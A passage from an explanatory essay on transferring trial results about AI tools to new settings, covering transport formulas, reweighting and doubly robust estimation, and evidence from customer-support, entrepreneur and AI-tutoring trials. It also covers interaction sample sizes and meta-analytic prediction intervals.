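After a negative answer, further assumptions can still allow a result to transfer, as Pearl and Bareinboim point out, because the theory covers the worst case, in which any variable may change the size of the effect. Suppose graders in the target take five marks off every report, whether or not its author used the chatbot. S points to the mark, so the distribution of marks does not transfer. But the average effect is the same as in the trial, because the five marks cancel when we subtract one mean from the other.

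Completeness also depends on the kind of data available. The theorem assumes that researchers have data on all the measured variables together, from experiments and observations in the source and from observations in the target. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm that the do-calculus is complete for several classical problems but show that it is incomplete when data come in arbitrary fragments. Their counterexample has four measured variables and three datasets, each containing only two of the variables. The datasets determine the answer, but the rules cannot derive it. Their theorems concern a single population, but they suggest that when researchers combine partial datasets, failing to derive a formula doesn't always prove that the effect is impossible to calculate.

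### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a trial of a writing assistant, 60% of participants are novices, who gain 12 points on average, and 40% are experts, who gain 2. The average effect is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. A company wants to use the result, but only 20% of its staff are novices. If experience is S-admissible, the transport formula gives an average effect for the company of 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, half the effect in the trial.

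Now suppose the assistant helps people more when they write in a second language, and nobody recorded who does. Half the novices and half the experts in the trial were second-language writers, but only a quarter of each group at the company are.

| Group | Gain | Share of the trial | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, second language | +18 | 30% | 5% |
| Novices, first language | +6 | 30% | 15% |
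| Experts, second language | +6 | 20% | 20% |
| Experts, first language | −2 | 20% | 60% |
| Average gain | | +8 | +1.8 |

The trial's average gains of 12 points for novices and 2 for experts are correct, but half of each group were second-language writers, and the company has a different mix. Its novices would gain 9 points and its experts nothing, so its true average gain is 1.8 points, and the adjusted prediction of 4 is more than twice that. In the diagram, the path S → language → mark stays open after adjusting for experience, so experience alone isn't S-admissible, but experience and language together are. If half the company's novices and half its experts were second-language writers, the prediction of 4 would be right even though nobody had measured language.

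### The statistical version

Statisticians reach the same formula by treating transfer as a missing-data problem, in which outcomes are known only for trial participants. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) lists five conditions. Three concern the trial itself, and a well-run trial of a clearly defined treatment should meet them. The fourth is exchangeability over participation: among people with the same measured characteristics, participants and non-participants would have the same mean outcome under each treatment. This condition plays the same role as S-admissibility, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it "strong and untestable". Measuring effect modifiers is enough to estimate the average effect, but predicting the mean outcome under each treatment also requires measuring other predictors of the outcome that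 differ between the trial and the target.

The fifth condition is overlap: every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial. If the trial had included no first-language experts, it would contain no information about 60% of the company's staff. Measuring more characteristics makes exchangeability more plausible but overlap less plausible. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of people, and half the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had no more than about 110 participants.

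Outcome modelling is one of three main ways to estimate the effect in the target. Researchers use the trial to fit a model that predicts outcomes from people's characteristics, usually a separate model for each treatment. They then apply these models to the people in the target and average the predictions. In the example without the language problem, they would predict a gain of 12 for each novice at the company and 2 for each expert, for an average gain of 4.

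Weighting makes the trial's participants resemble the target population. The trial has 60 novices and 40 experts, and the company has 20 novices and 80 experts. Each novice in the trial therefore counts as 20/60, or one third of a person, and each expert counts as 80/40, or two people. These weights are the inverse odds of being in the trial, and the weighted average gain is again 4. Unequal weights reduce precision because the result depends heavily on 40 experts. If outcomes vary as much among novices as among experts, the weighted trial is about as informative as one with 60 equally weighted participants.

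Doubly robust methods combine weighting with an outcome model. Researchers start with the model's average prediction for the target and add the weighted average of its errors in the trial. Suppose the model ignores experience and predicts a gain of 8 for everybody, which is 4 too low for novices and 6 too high for experts. Novices make up 20% of the weighted trial and experts 80%. The correction is therefore 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −4, which brings the estimate from 8 to the correct 4. In large samples, the estimate is also right if the weights are wrong but the outcome model is correct.

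Dahabreh and colleagues compared these methods in simulations. In one, about 200 of 2,000 people joined a trial, and people who would gain more were more likely to join. The average effect in the whole group was 1, and the unadjusted trial result overestimated the effect for non-participants by 0.77. All three methods removed most or all of this bias. Outcome modelling gave the most precise estimates, while the better weighting method had about fifteen times the variance. But the simulations gave every method a correctly specified model, which researchers can't count on having in practice.

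They also analysed a trial of heart surgery in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to randomization. Among participants with complete records, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from an 8.7-point reduction to a 2.7-point increase. For patients who had declined randomization, the methods gave reductions of 1.3 to 1.9 points, again with intervals that included zero. The adjustment changed little because the two groups of patients were similar, and it could not reduce the imprecision of the trial's estimate.

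When overlap fails, weighting doesn't work because the trial has no participants similar to some people in the target population. An outcome model will still produce an estimate for those people, but only by extrapolating to them from the trial's participants. Dahabreh and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the target population to people who could have joined the trial. For example, if a trial excluded patients aged 85 or over, its result should not be applied to them.

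Taking part in a trial can also change the outcome directly, which a causal diagram shows as an arrow from S to Y. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly chose which people would be asked for informed consent and then gave everybody a placebo. People who had not been asked reported a better effect on their sleep than those who had. Similarly, participants in a study of AI who know that researchers will grade their work may try harder than they would in their ordinary jobs. Reweighting the results by experience or age can't correct for this extra effort.

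### Does the diagram assume what is in doubt?

A common objection, which Deaton and Cartwright also raised, is that researchers who can draw the diagram must already know what they wanted to find out. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, but reply that nobody can justify a transfer without that knowledge. A manager who expects the trial's 8 points at the company has assumed that no open path leads from S to the effect, and one who expects 4 has assumed that experience blocks every path from S to the effect. Drawing the diagram makes these assumptions visible, so a colleague can point to a missing arrow and ask about language. Researchers also only have to say where the populations may differ, not by how much.

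This answers the objection that the reasoning is circular, but researchers still need reasons for leaving arrows out of the diagram. Data from the target population can provide some of the evidence. Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010), in *The Use of Propensity Scores to Assess the Generalizability of Results*, propose weighting a trial's comparison group to resemble the target population, then checking whether the group's weighted outcomes match those observed in that population. Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015), in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, designed a similar check for a British trial of telehealth with 3,230 adults. They matched the trial's comparison group with non-participants on 65 characteristics from medical records to see whether the two groups had similar outcomes under usual care.

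The check can also use people who received the treatment. In *From SATE to PATT*, Hartman, Grieve and colleagues studied a heart-monitoring catheter for critically ill patients. In the trial, 68% of the patients who received the catheter died in hospital, compared with 59% of those who received it in ordinary care. If the measured characteristics explain this gap, it should disappear once researchers reweight the trial's patients to match those in ordinary care on these characteristics. Hartman and colleagues recommend making stronger assumptions than the calculation requires, because the stronger ones can be tested this way.

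Before people in the target start using a new AI model, researchers can check only the comparison group. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it gives limited reassurance. If first-language and second-language writers at the company score equally well with a search engine, the check will pass even though the prediction of 4 is too high by 2.2.

Researchers who don't know the graph can also search for S-admissible sets statistically, and *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for doing so. They can also calculate how much a doubtful arrow matters. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* presents methods for cases where the trial recorded a modifier but the target has no data on it. If the trial had recorded language, the company could work out that its average gain must lie between −0.4 points, if none of its staff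 write in a second language, and 8.4 points, if all of them do. If it would buy the assistant for any gain above 1 point, and the share of second-language writers is the same among novices and experts, it only needs to know whether that share is more than about 16%.

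## Do effects of AI carry over between groups of users and settings?

When researchers reweight a trial's result for another population, they assume that each kind of user gains as much there as in the trial. Researchers have now studied AI in enough workplaces and schools to test this assumption, and it often fails. Weak performers gain most from AI in some settings and lose from it in others.

### Customer support agents

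The standard example of AI helping beginners the most comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The employer introduced it in stages, without randomizing, so the researchers compared agents who already had the assistant with those who did not have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

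In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents and suggested that the assistant spreads the practices of the most able agents to everyone else. According to reading notes on the study, also titled *Generative AI at work* (2025), the assistant was based on GPT-3, and weaker agents gained more because its suggestions were drawn from highly productive colleagues.

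*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with a similar tool at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 agents had an assistant, built on the company's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The other agents had only the usual tools, including a searchable library of prepared replies. Access to the assistant made agents 7.9% faster at identifying the problem and shortened whole chats by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

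Agents with low earlier ratings improved most here too. But ratings fell for the top fifth of agents, and more of their customers contacted support again. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones stayed away from a chat for longer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

The two studies agree if a "beginner" is someone who performs worse than colleagues. They agree less if a beginner is someone new to the job, because everyone in the Alibaba experiment had worked there for less than a year, and some of them did worse with AI. For a talented newcomer, "AI helps beginners most" therefore gives opposite predictions depending on which definition is used.

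How much people use a tool also varies. Alibaba's agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant had about four times the effect of having access to it. Agents with lower ratings tended to use the assistant more, so some of their larger gain from access may reflect heavier use. In a company where agents use the tool differently, the gap in gains between weak and strong agents could be wider or narrower even if each suggestion helped just as much.

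### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the reverse pattern. They gave a random subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant powered by GPT-4, and compared their revenues and profits over five months with those of the rest. They could not rule out an average effect of zero. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

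Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the gap to which advice people chose to act on. In its summary of the study, ICTworks, a website about technology in developing countries, says instead that weak performers asked for help with harder problems, which may have been beyond the assistant. The difference matters when applying the result to a later model. A more capable model could solve harder problems, but it would help less if owners still had to choose among suggestions that did not all suit their business.

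### Why does the pattern reverse?

Ni and colleagues describe three ways AI may affect workers. It may replace experience that a worker lacks, which favours weak performers. It may complement expertise, which favours strong ones. Or it may disrupt established routines, which hurts people whose routines were good. All three can happen at once, and their relative strength could differ between a call centre and a market stall, as an invented example shows.

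Suppose an assistant makes some suitable suggestions and some unsuitable ones. A suitable suggestion adds 10 points to a weak performer's result but only 4 to a strong performer's, because the strong performer already knew most of it. An unsuitable suggestion lowers the result by 10 points if the person follows it. Weak performers follow 80% of the unsuitable suggestions, and strong performers follow 10%.

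| Share of suggestions that are suitable | Average effect on weak performers | Average effect on strong performers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +9.1 | +3.8 |
| 40% | −0.8 | +1.0 |

The people are the same in both rows, and both groups receive the same advice. With these numbers, weak performers gain more than strong ones when more than 54% of the suggestions are suitable. If the distraction of reading the suggestions also lowers everyone's performance by 5 points, strong performers in the first row lose a little over 1 point overall while weak ones still gain about 4, which resembles the pattern at Alibaba.

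Customer support plausibly belongs near the first row, because customers repeatedly bring the same kinds of problem and past chats show which replies worked. A small business owner faces open-ended decisions with no record of correct answers. But nobody has measured the share of suitable advice in both settings, and other differences could contribute. Low ratings at a call centre mostly reflect how an agent works, whereas low profits may reflect a bad location or a lack of money, which advice can't fix.

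Reweighting the customer support study by skill could not have predicted the Kenyan losses. Every skill group in that study became faster, so any mixture of those groups would have too. In a selection diagram, an arrow from S points to the outcome itself because skill affects the outcome differently in the two settings.

The claim that AI helps beginners most therefore needs qualifying before we apply it to other users and settings. A narrower claim is easier to defend, that weak performers should gain most where nearly all the AI's suggestions fit the case at hand and strong performers already know what it would tell them. An employer can check both conditions by having experienced staff grade a sample of suggestions before anyone else uses the tool.

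### Three trials of AI tutors

Studies of AI in education also conflict. Of three large randomized trials reported in 2026, one found a sizeable gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classrooms used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49).

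*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what we would expect from earlier research on the same platform without AI.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 undergraduates, to teach with or without an AI assistant on the course website. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which chance could more easily explain.

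The students differed in age, country and preparation, but so did nearly everything else.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaced by 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks | Khanmigo, attached to Khan Academy's exercises | Assistant based on GPT-4o that could draw on course materials |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | During daily remedial sessions, if they chose to ask | Whenever they liked, if at all |
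| Amount of use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median student sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Outcome | Test written by an outside company | The district's regular test | Final course grade |

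### Use, teaching and the outcome

Differences in use explain much of why Sierra Leone's gain was larger than Tennessee's. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI trained the teachers, told them when to use Gemini, and stationed a monitor in every school to keep the devices working. They estimate that 12 hours of use raised a student's score by 0.38 standard deviations. Roughly 5% of students use educational software as intended. If only that share reached 12 hours elsewhere, with the same gain for those students and none for the rest, the average gain would be 0.02 standard deviations.

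In Tennessee the software was free and students had time set aside for it, but few wanted to discuss mathematics with a chatbot. They messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and about one in seven messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that a keen student could use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

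In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the platform's founder, emphasizes the trial's estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That is the better figure for a school that can keep students in the programme all year. A district deciding whether to introduce it should expect something closer to 0.06 to 0.08, because some students will leave the remedial sessions partway through. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI tutor, because many students in the comparison group practised on other software and the programme differed from theirs in more ways than the tutor.

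Low use can explain a small effect but not a large negative one. If the Maryland assistant had harmed only the 15% of students who tried it, they would have had to lose an implausibly large average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15). Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes this objection without the arithmetic and adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers. The others had left it in the default mode, which supplies answers directly. Either having the assistant in the course changed something for students who never opened it, such as how their instructors taught, or the estimate is badly off. With only 30 instructors, a few unusually strict or lenient graders could shift the estimate considerably. The result is weak evidence about what happens when AI actually tutors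 students.

A larger trial, with 7,200 students, also makes it unlikely that the result arose simply because the participants were university students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors of applied science and mathematics courses to build AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start using them a term earlier. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations when analyzed by student and by 0.26 when analyzed by class.

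Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the tools. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare the instructors' tools with standard ones, and the instructors in Maryland could also choose materials and settings. Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams, whereas a final grade can include homework and participation. Such measures can disagree, as in the Codex experiment. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial in a course on mathematical proof, where students with early access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework. Their estimated score on a midterm without AI was 2.47 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

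Trials that vary one feature at a time are a better guide to which results carry over. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomized whether practice software included AI, and separately whether students had to master a skill before moving on, among over 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district. The AI helped students recover from mistakes. On a test a week later, students who had both the AI and the mastery rule showed the most encouraging gains, though even these were only marginally significant. Supervision also matters for software without AI. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 Indian boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, and strengthened the support for using it.

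These trials give little support to the idea that AI tutors help weak students most. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier mathematics skill. If that relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations, and a student who started one above gained about 0.45. In Maryland, estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups, but could rule out only large ones.

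We can't reliably predict the effect in the next school from an average over many trials either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* puts the mean effect in 14 other studies at 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That interval describes the uncertainty about the mean, so individual trials can fall well outside it. The Maryland estimate is far below it. In British schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 in science, although almost a third of the students missed the final test.

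### From a task to a whole job

Most trials of AI at work measure one task, while employers and forecasters want to know about the whole job. The Alibaba data allow a small comparison between one stage of a chat and the whole chat. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat, so a 7.9% saving at that stage would by itself shorten the chat by 3 seconds, or 0.6%. Chats became 1.1% shorter, which fits the finding that agents with the assistant also replied faster in later stages.

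Large time savings on single tasks can amount to a small share of the working week. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations in which people reported that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working hours. Someone would save that much by halving the time needed for a task that takes up 5.6% of the week.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied a standard economic formula to this step. It concerns AI researchers who divide their time between coding and everything else:

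U = [b g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, b is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and s is how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa compares coding and other work to left and right shoes when s is low, since more of one is nearly useless without the other, and to butter and margarine when s is high.

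The formula follows from letting researchers divide their hours in the best way. Measure code (c) and other work (o) relative to their levels before AI, and let total output be [b c^r + (1 − b) o^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s. When each hour of coding produces g times as much, output is highest if the share of time spent on coding is b g^(s−1) / [b g^(s−1) + 1 − b]. Putting that share back into the expression for output gives U. For a researcher who used to code half the time and now codes three times as fast, the results are:

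| s | Rise in total output (U) | Time then spent coding | Code produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 37% | 2.2 times as much |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 50% | 3 times as much |
| 2 | 2 times | 75% | 4.5 times as much |

At s = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so we use its limit, g^b. When s is below 1, the other work limits how much total output can grow. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.5, even instantaneous coding would only quadruple total output.

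The same threefold speed-up is worth less to someone who codes less. If coding took up 20% of the time before AI, U is 1.2 when s = 0.5 and 1.4 when s = 2. So even if a trial measures the speed-up perfectly, its results could mislead a company whose staff divide their time differently from the trial's participants.

A task-level trial usually measures only g, and Kwa warns that predictions from g alone depend heavily on s. With b = 0.5, an eightfold speed-up gives a U of 2.2 if s = 0.5 and 4.5 if s = 2. Estimating U from the amount of code people produce avoids most of this problem, because that amount already reflects how they have rearranged their time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Over the same range of s, that implies a U between about 2.75 and 2.9.

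Even this narrow range depends on treating every line of code as equally valuable. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may use it to produce programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for length with a rough figure from METR's early-2025 trial and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with other work, and including it would raise U.

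The formula also assumes that people are free to rearrange their hours. If a manager keeps coding at half the day, a threefold speed-up in coding multiplies output by 1.5 instead of 1.6 when s = 0.5, and by 1.9 instead of 2 when s = 2. An employer can estimate b from timesheets before buying the tool, but evidence about s comes after people have used it long enough to change how they spend their time.

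## Which analyses of varying effects would justify a transfer?

The effect of AI access differs between call centres, Kenyan businesses and schools, but knowing this isn't enough to predict the effect in a new setting. To justify a transfer, researchers must have measured the effect modifiers that differ between source and target, and estimated their influence precisely enough for the decision at hand. They also need evidence that little variation remains after they allow for these modifiers. In the worked example of the writing assistant, the gains of novices and experts were given exactly, so the transport formula could turn a gain of 8 points into a prediction of 4. A real trial only estimates those gains, often poorly.

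### Causes and markers

Some modifiers cause an effect to vary, while others only mark the people for whom it is larger or smaller. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of codeine, whose side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because different variants of the CYP2D6 gene are common in the two countries. The gene causes the variation because it affects how the body processes drugs. Ethnicity is only a marker because it helps predict which variant a person has.

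Researchers can adjust for a marker as long as its relationship to the cause is the same in the target. In the example of Los Angeles and New York, adjusting for language skills gave a wrong answer because New Yorkers acquired those skills at a younger age.

Whether a modifier causes the variation matters even more when someone plans to change the modifier. A trial that randomizes access to AI does not randomize experience, so novices may gain more because they are younger or have simpler tasks. If so, giving them more experience would not reduce their gain. Researchers can sometimes test for causation by randomizing the modifier too, as Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did with the rule that students must master a skill before moving on.

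### How many participants does an interaction need?

Researchers usually study a modifier by naming it before they see the data and testing whether the effect differs between groups. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. Naming the modifier in advance matters because researchers who test twenty unrelated modifiers at the 5% level, none of which changes the effect, have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰).

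Interactions need far larger samples than average effects. Suppose N people take part, half of them with AI, and outcomes have standard deviation σ. The mean of each half has variance σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N. The effect is the difference between the two means, so its variance is 4σ²/N and its standard error is

2σ/√N

Now suppose half the participants are novices and half are experts. Each group has N/2 people, so the variance of the effect within each group is 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between these two effects. Its variance is therefore 16σ²/N and its standard error is

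4σ/√N

If half of a trial's participants are experts, the interaction (the difference in effect between experts and non-experts) has twice the standard error of the average effect, so the trial needs four times as many people to estimate it as precisely. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its standard error must be halved again to give the same chance of detecting it, which brings the total to 16 times as many people. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a study needs about 200 people. For an interaction of 0.2, it needs over 3,100, and almost three times that if only a tenth of the participants are experts.

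The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. If half were novices, the 95% interval for the difference between novices' and experts' gains would extend about 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A study of this size will usually find no significant difference even when a large one exists, so failing to find one is no evidence that effects are uniform.

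A transfer needs a more precise estimate of the interaction when the target differs more from the trial. If half of the trial's participants are novices but only a fifth of the target's staff are, the adjustment equals 0.3 times the interaction, and in the 110-person study the adjustment's interval would extend 0.22 standard deviations either way. If novices made up 45% of the target's staff, the adjustment would be only 0.05 times the interaction, so the same uncertainty would hardly matter.

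### Causal forests and grouped effects

Researchers who don't know which modifiers matter can use an algorithm to search for them. A causal tree divides participants by their characteristics, such as age above or below 30, and at each step picks the division that makes the estimated effects on the two sides differ most. Researchers commonly use one half of the sample to choose the divisions and the other half to estimate the effect in each group, because using the same data for both would exaggerate chance differences. A causal forest averages many such trees, each built from a different random part of the data, to predict the effect for any combination of characteristics.

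Researchers can't check a prediction for a single person, but they can check predictions for groups. They build the forest with half of the participants, use it to rank the other half by predicted gain, and split the ranked people into fifths. They then compare people with and without AI within each fifth to see whether those with the largest predicted gains gained the most. In a study of 5,000 people, each fifth contains 500, and the 95% interval for AI's effect in that fifth extends about 0.18 standard deviations either way. In a study of 110 people, each fifth contains 11, and the interval extends about 1.2 standard deviations either way, which is too wide to be useful.

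Passing this check shows that the forest predicts well for people like those in the trial. The forest can use only the characteristics researchers recorded, over the range they observed. If nobody in the trial was over 60, each tree assigns a 70-year-old the effect it estimated for the oldest participants who were otherwise similar.

### Differences or ratios?

Whether an effect is the same in two places depends on how we express it. Suppose 10% of people in a trial complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI. In the target, 40% already complete it without AI. Researchers who expect the effect to be the same there could mean any of the following:

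| What stays the same | Value in the trial | Predicted completion with AI in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in completion rates | 10 points | 50% |
| Ratio of completion rates | 2 | 80% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.89 | 47% |
| Ratio of the odds of completion | 2.25 | 60% |

If people in the two places start from different rates, an effect that is constant on one of these scales will generally vary on the others. Finding no interaction on one scale therefore doesn't justify a transfer on another. Sometimes a scale is clearly wrong. For example, if 60% of people in the target completed the task without AI, a constant ratio of 2 would mean that 120% complete it with AI.

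Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend choosing the scale based on how the treatment works. Suppose AI prevents one in nine of the failures that would otherwise occur and never causes one. If that share is the same in both places, the ratio of failure rates is constant and 47% is the right prediction. The assumption that AI never causes a failure is doubtful because people sometimes follow bad advice. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that the resulting error is small if AI rarely causes failures or if the two places start from similar rates.

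A treatment that does nothing is an exception, because its effect is zero on every scale. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Researchers could reasonably extend that result to another country even if heart disease had different, unmeasured causes there.

### Five studies and a sixth setting

Variation between studies is often more informative than variation within one. Suppose five studies of AI assistance find effects of −0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.65 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their mean is 0.30 and their variance is 0.0725. Chance error accounts for 0.10² = 0.01 of that variance. The remaining 0.0625 is the estimated variance of the true effects, which gives them a standard deviation of √0.0625 = 0.25. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0725/5) = 0.12.

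The normal 95% interval for the mean is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.12, or 0.06 to 0.54. Readers may conclude that AI assistance will help in the next setting too, but this interval only describes uncertainty about the average over many settings. The true effect in one new setting also differs from that average, typically by about 0.25. The prediction interval combines both sources of uncertainty:

0.30 ± 3.18 × √(0.12² + 0.25²) = −0.58 to 1.18

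The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 because five studies give only a rough estimate of the spread. The larger value comes from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, following the common convention of subtracting two from the number of studies. On the same assumptions, there is about an 82% chance that the effect in the new setting is positive. That might be enough for an office choosing cheap software, but it would be poor grounds for assuming that a model gives dangerous users no help.

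More studies narrow the interval for the mean much more than the prediction interval. With 50 studies and the same mean and spread, the interval for the mean would be about 0.23 to 0.37, but the prediction interval would still be about −0.21 to 0.81. The only way to make the prediction interval much narrower is to explain why the effects differ.

Hierarchical models estimate the mean, the spread and the effect in each study together. They use partial pooling, a compromise between taking each study's result at face value and assuming that all studies share one effect. Treating the mean and spread as known, the estimate for each study keeps this share of its distance from the mean:

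spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The study that found 0.65 keeps 86% of its distance from the average of 0.30, so its estimate falls to 0.60. If its standard error were 0.30 instead of 0.10, it would keep 41% and fall to 0.44, because a small study's extreme result is more likely to be due to chance. Partial pooling improves the estimates for settings already studied. For a setting with no data, the best estimate is still 0.30, with a wide prediction interval. That interval is valid only if the new setting could plausibly have been one of the settings in the original collection.

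Researchers can add modifiers to a hierarchical model, such as each study's share of novices. If a modifier explains most of the differences between studies, less variation is left unexplained and the prediction interval narrows. But with only five studies, a modifier can easily appear to explain the differences by chance. If researchers test twenty features that are unrelated to the results and to each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a correlation with the results stronger than 0.88 in either direction.

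### Predicting a study that was left out

A better test of an explanation is to hide one study's result, predict it from the other studies, and compare the prediction with the actual result. If we predict each of the five results from the mean of the other four, the average error is 0.25, nearly as large as the average effect. A modifier is useful for transfer if including it clearly reduces these errors. Researchers can run the same test on AI models if they have comparable results for several of them, by hiding one model's results and predicting them from the rest.

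*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) reports a large test of this kind, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data covered 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, the researchers predicted the result at one from the data at the other, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time. Sometimes they did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Conditions were favourable for a transfer, since the laboratories had followed the same procedures as closely as they could.

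The measured characteristics still gave a rough indication of how large the unexplained difference between two sites could be. Jin and colleagues found that, on a standard scale, the unexplained difference was usually no larger than the difference in the participants' measured characteristics. When they widened the intervals on that assumption, coverage reached 95% in most cases. They expect this pattern only where sites differ in many small, accidental ways. It may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people. It may also not hold when the AI model changes, because that change is deliberate and in one direction too.

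Modifiers that belong to a whole site are harder to deal with, because a study at one site has only one value of each. Suppose a firm that offers neither training nor technical support gains 2 points from an AI tool, and a firm that offers both gains 14. If the two contributions add up, training and support together add 12 points, but the data don't show how to divide them, so a third firm that offers only training could gain almost any amount. If we assume that neither contributes more than 10 points, training must add between 2 and 10, and the third firm will gain between 4 and 12. Studying more people at the first two firms would not narrow that range.

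This example adapts one by Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, who applied the same reasoning to trials of microcredit in seven countries. They left out one country at a time and predicted how access to loans had affected household revenues there. They considered interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. With their squares and combinations, these three site features make nine terms, but the remaining six countries provide only five independent comparisons.

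The hidden trials had found similar effects, 79.8 units of revenue in Bosnia and 80.9 in Morocco. For Bosnia, Boyarsky and colleagues first capped the influence of each term and assumed that higher interest rates do not make access to credit more beneficial. The possible effects still ranged from large losses to large gains. Adding the assumption that no squared or combined term matters more than any single feature narrowed the range to 37.1 to 127.3. For Morocco, the same assumptions left a range from −1,653 to 4,763. Morocco's lending conditions differed from the average of the other countries mostly in ways that those countries' results gave no information about.

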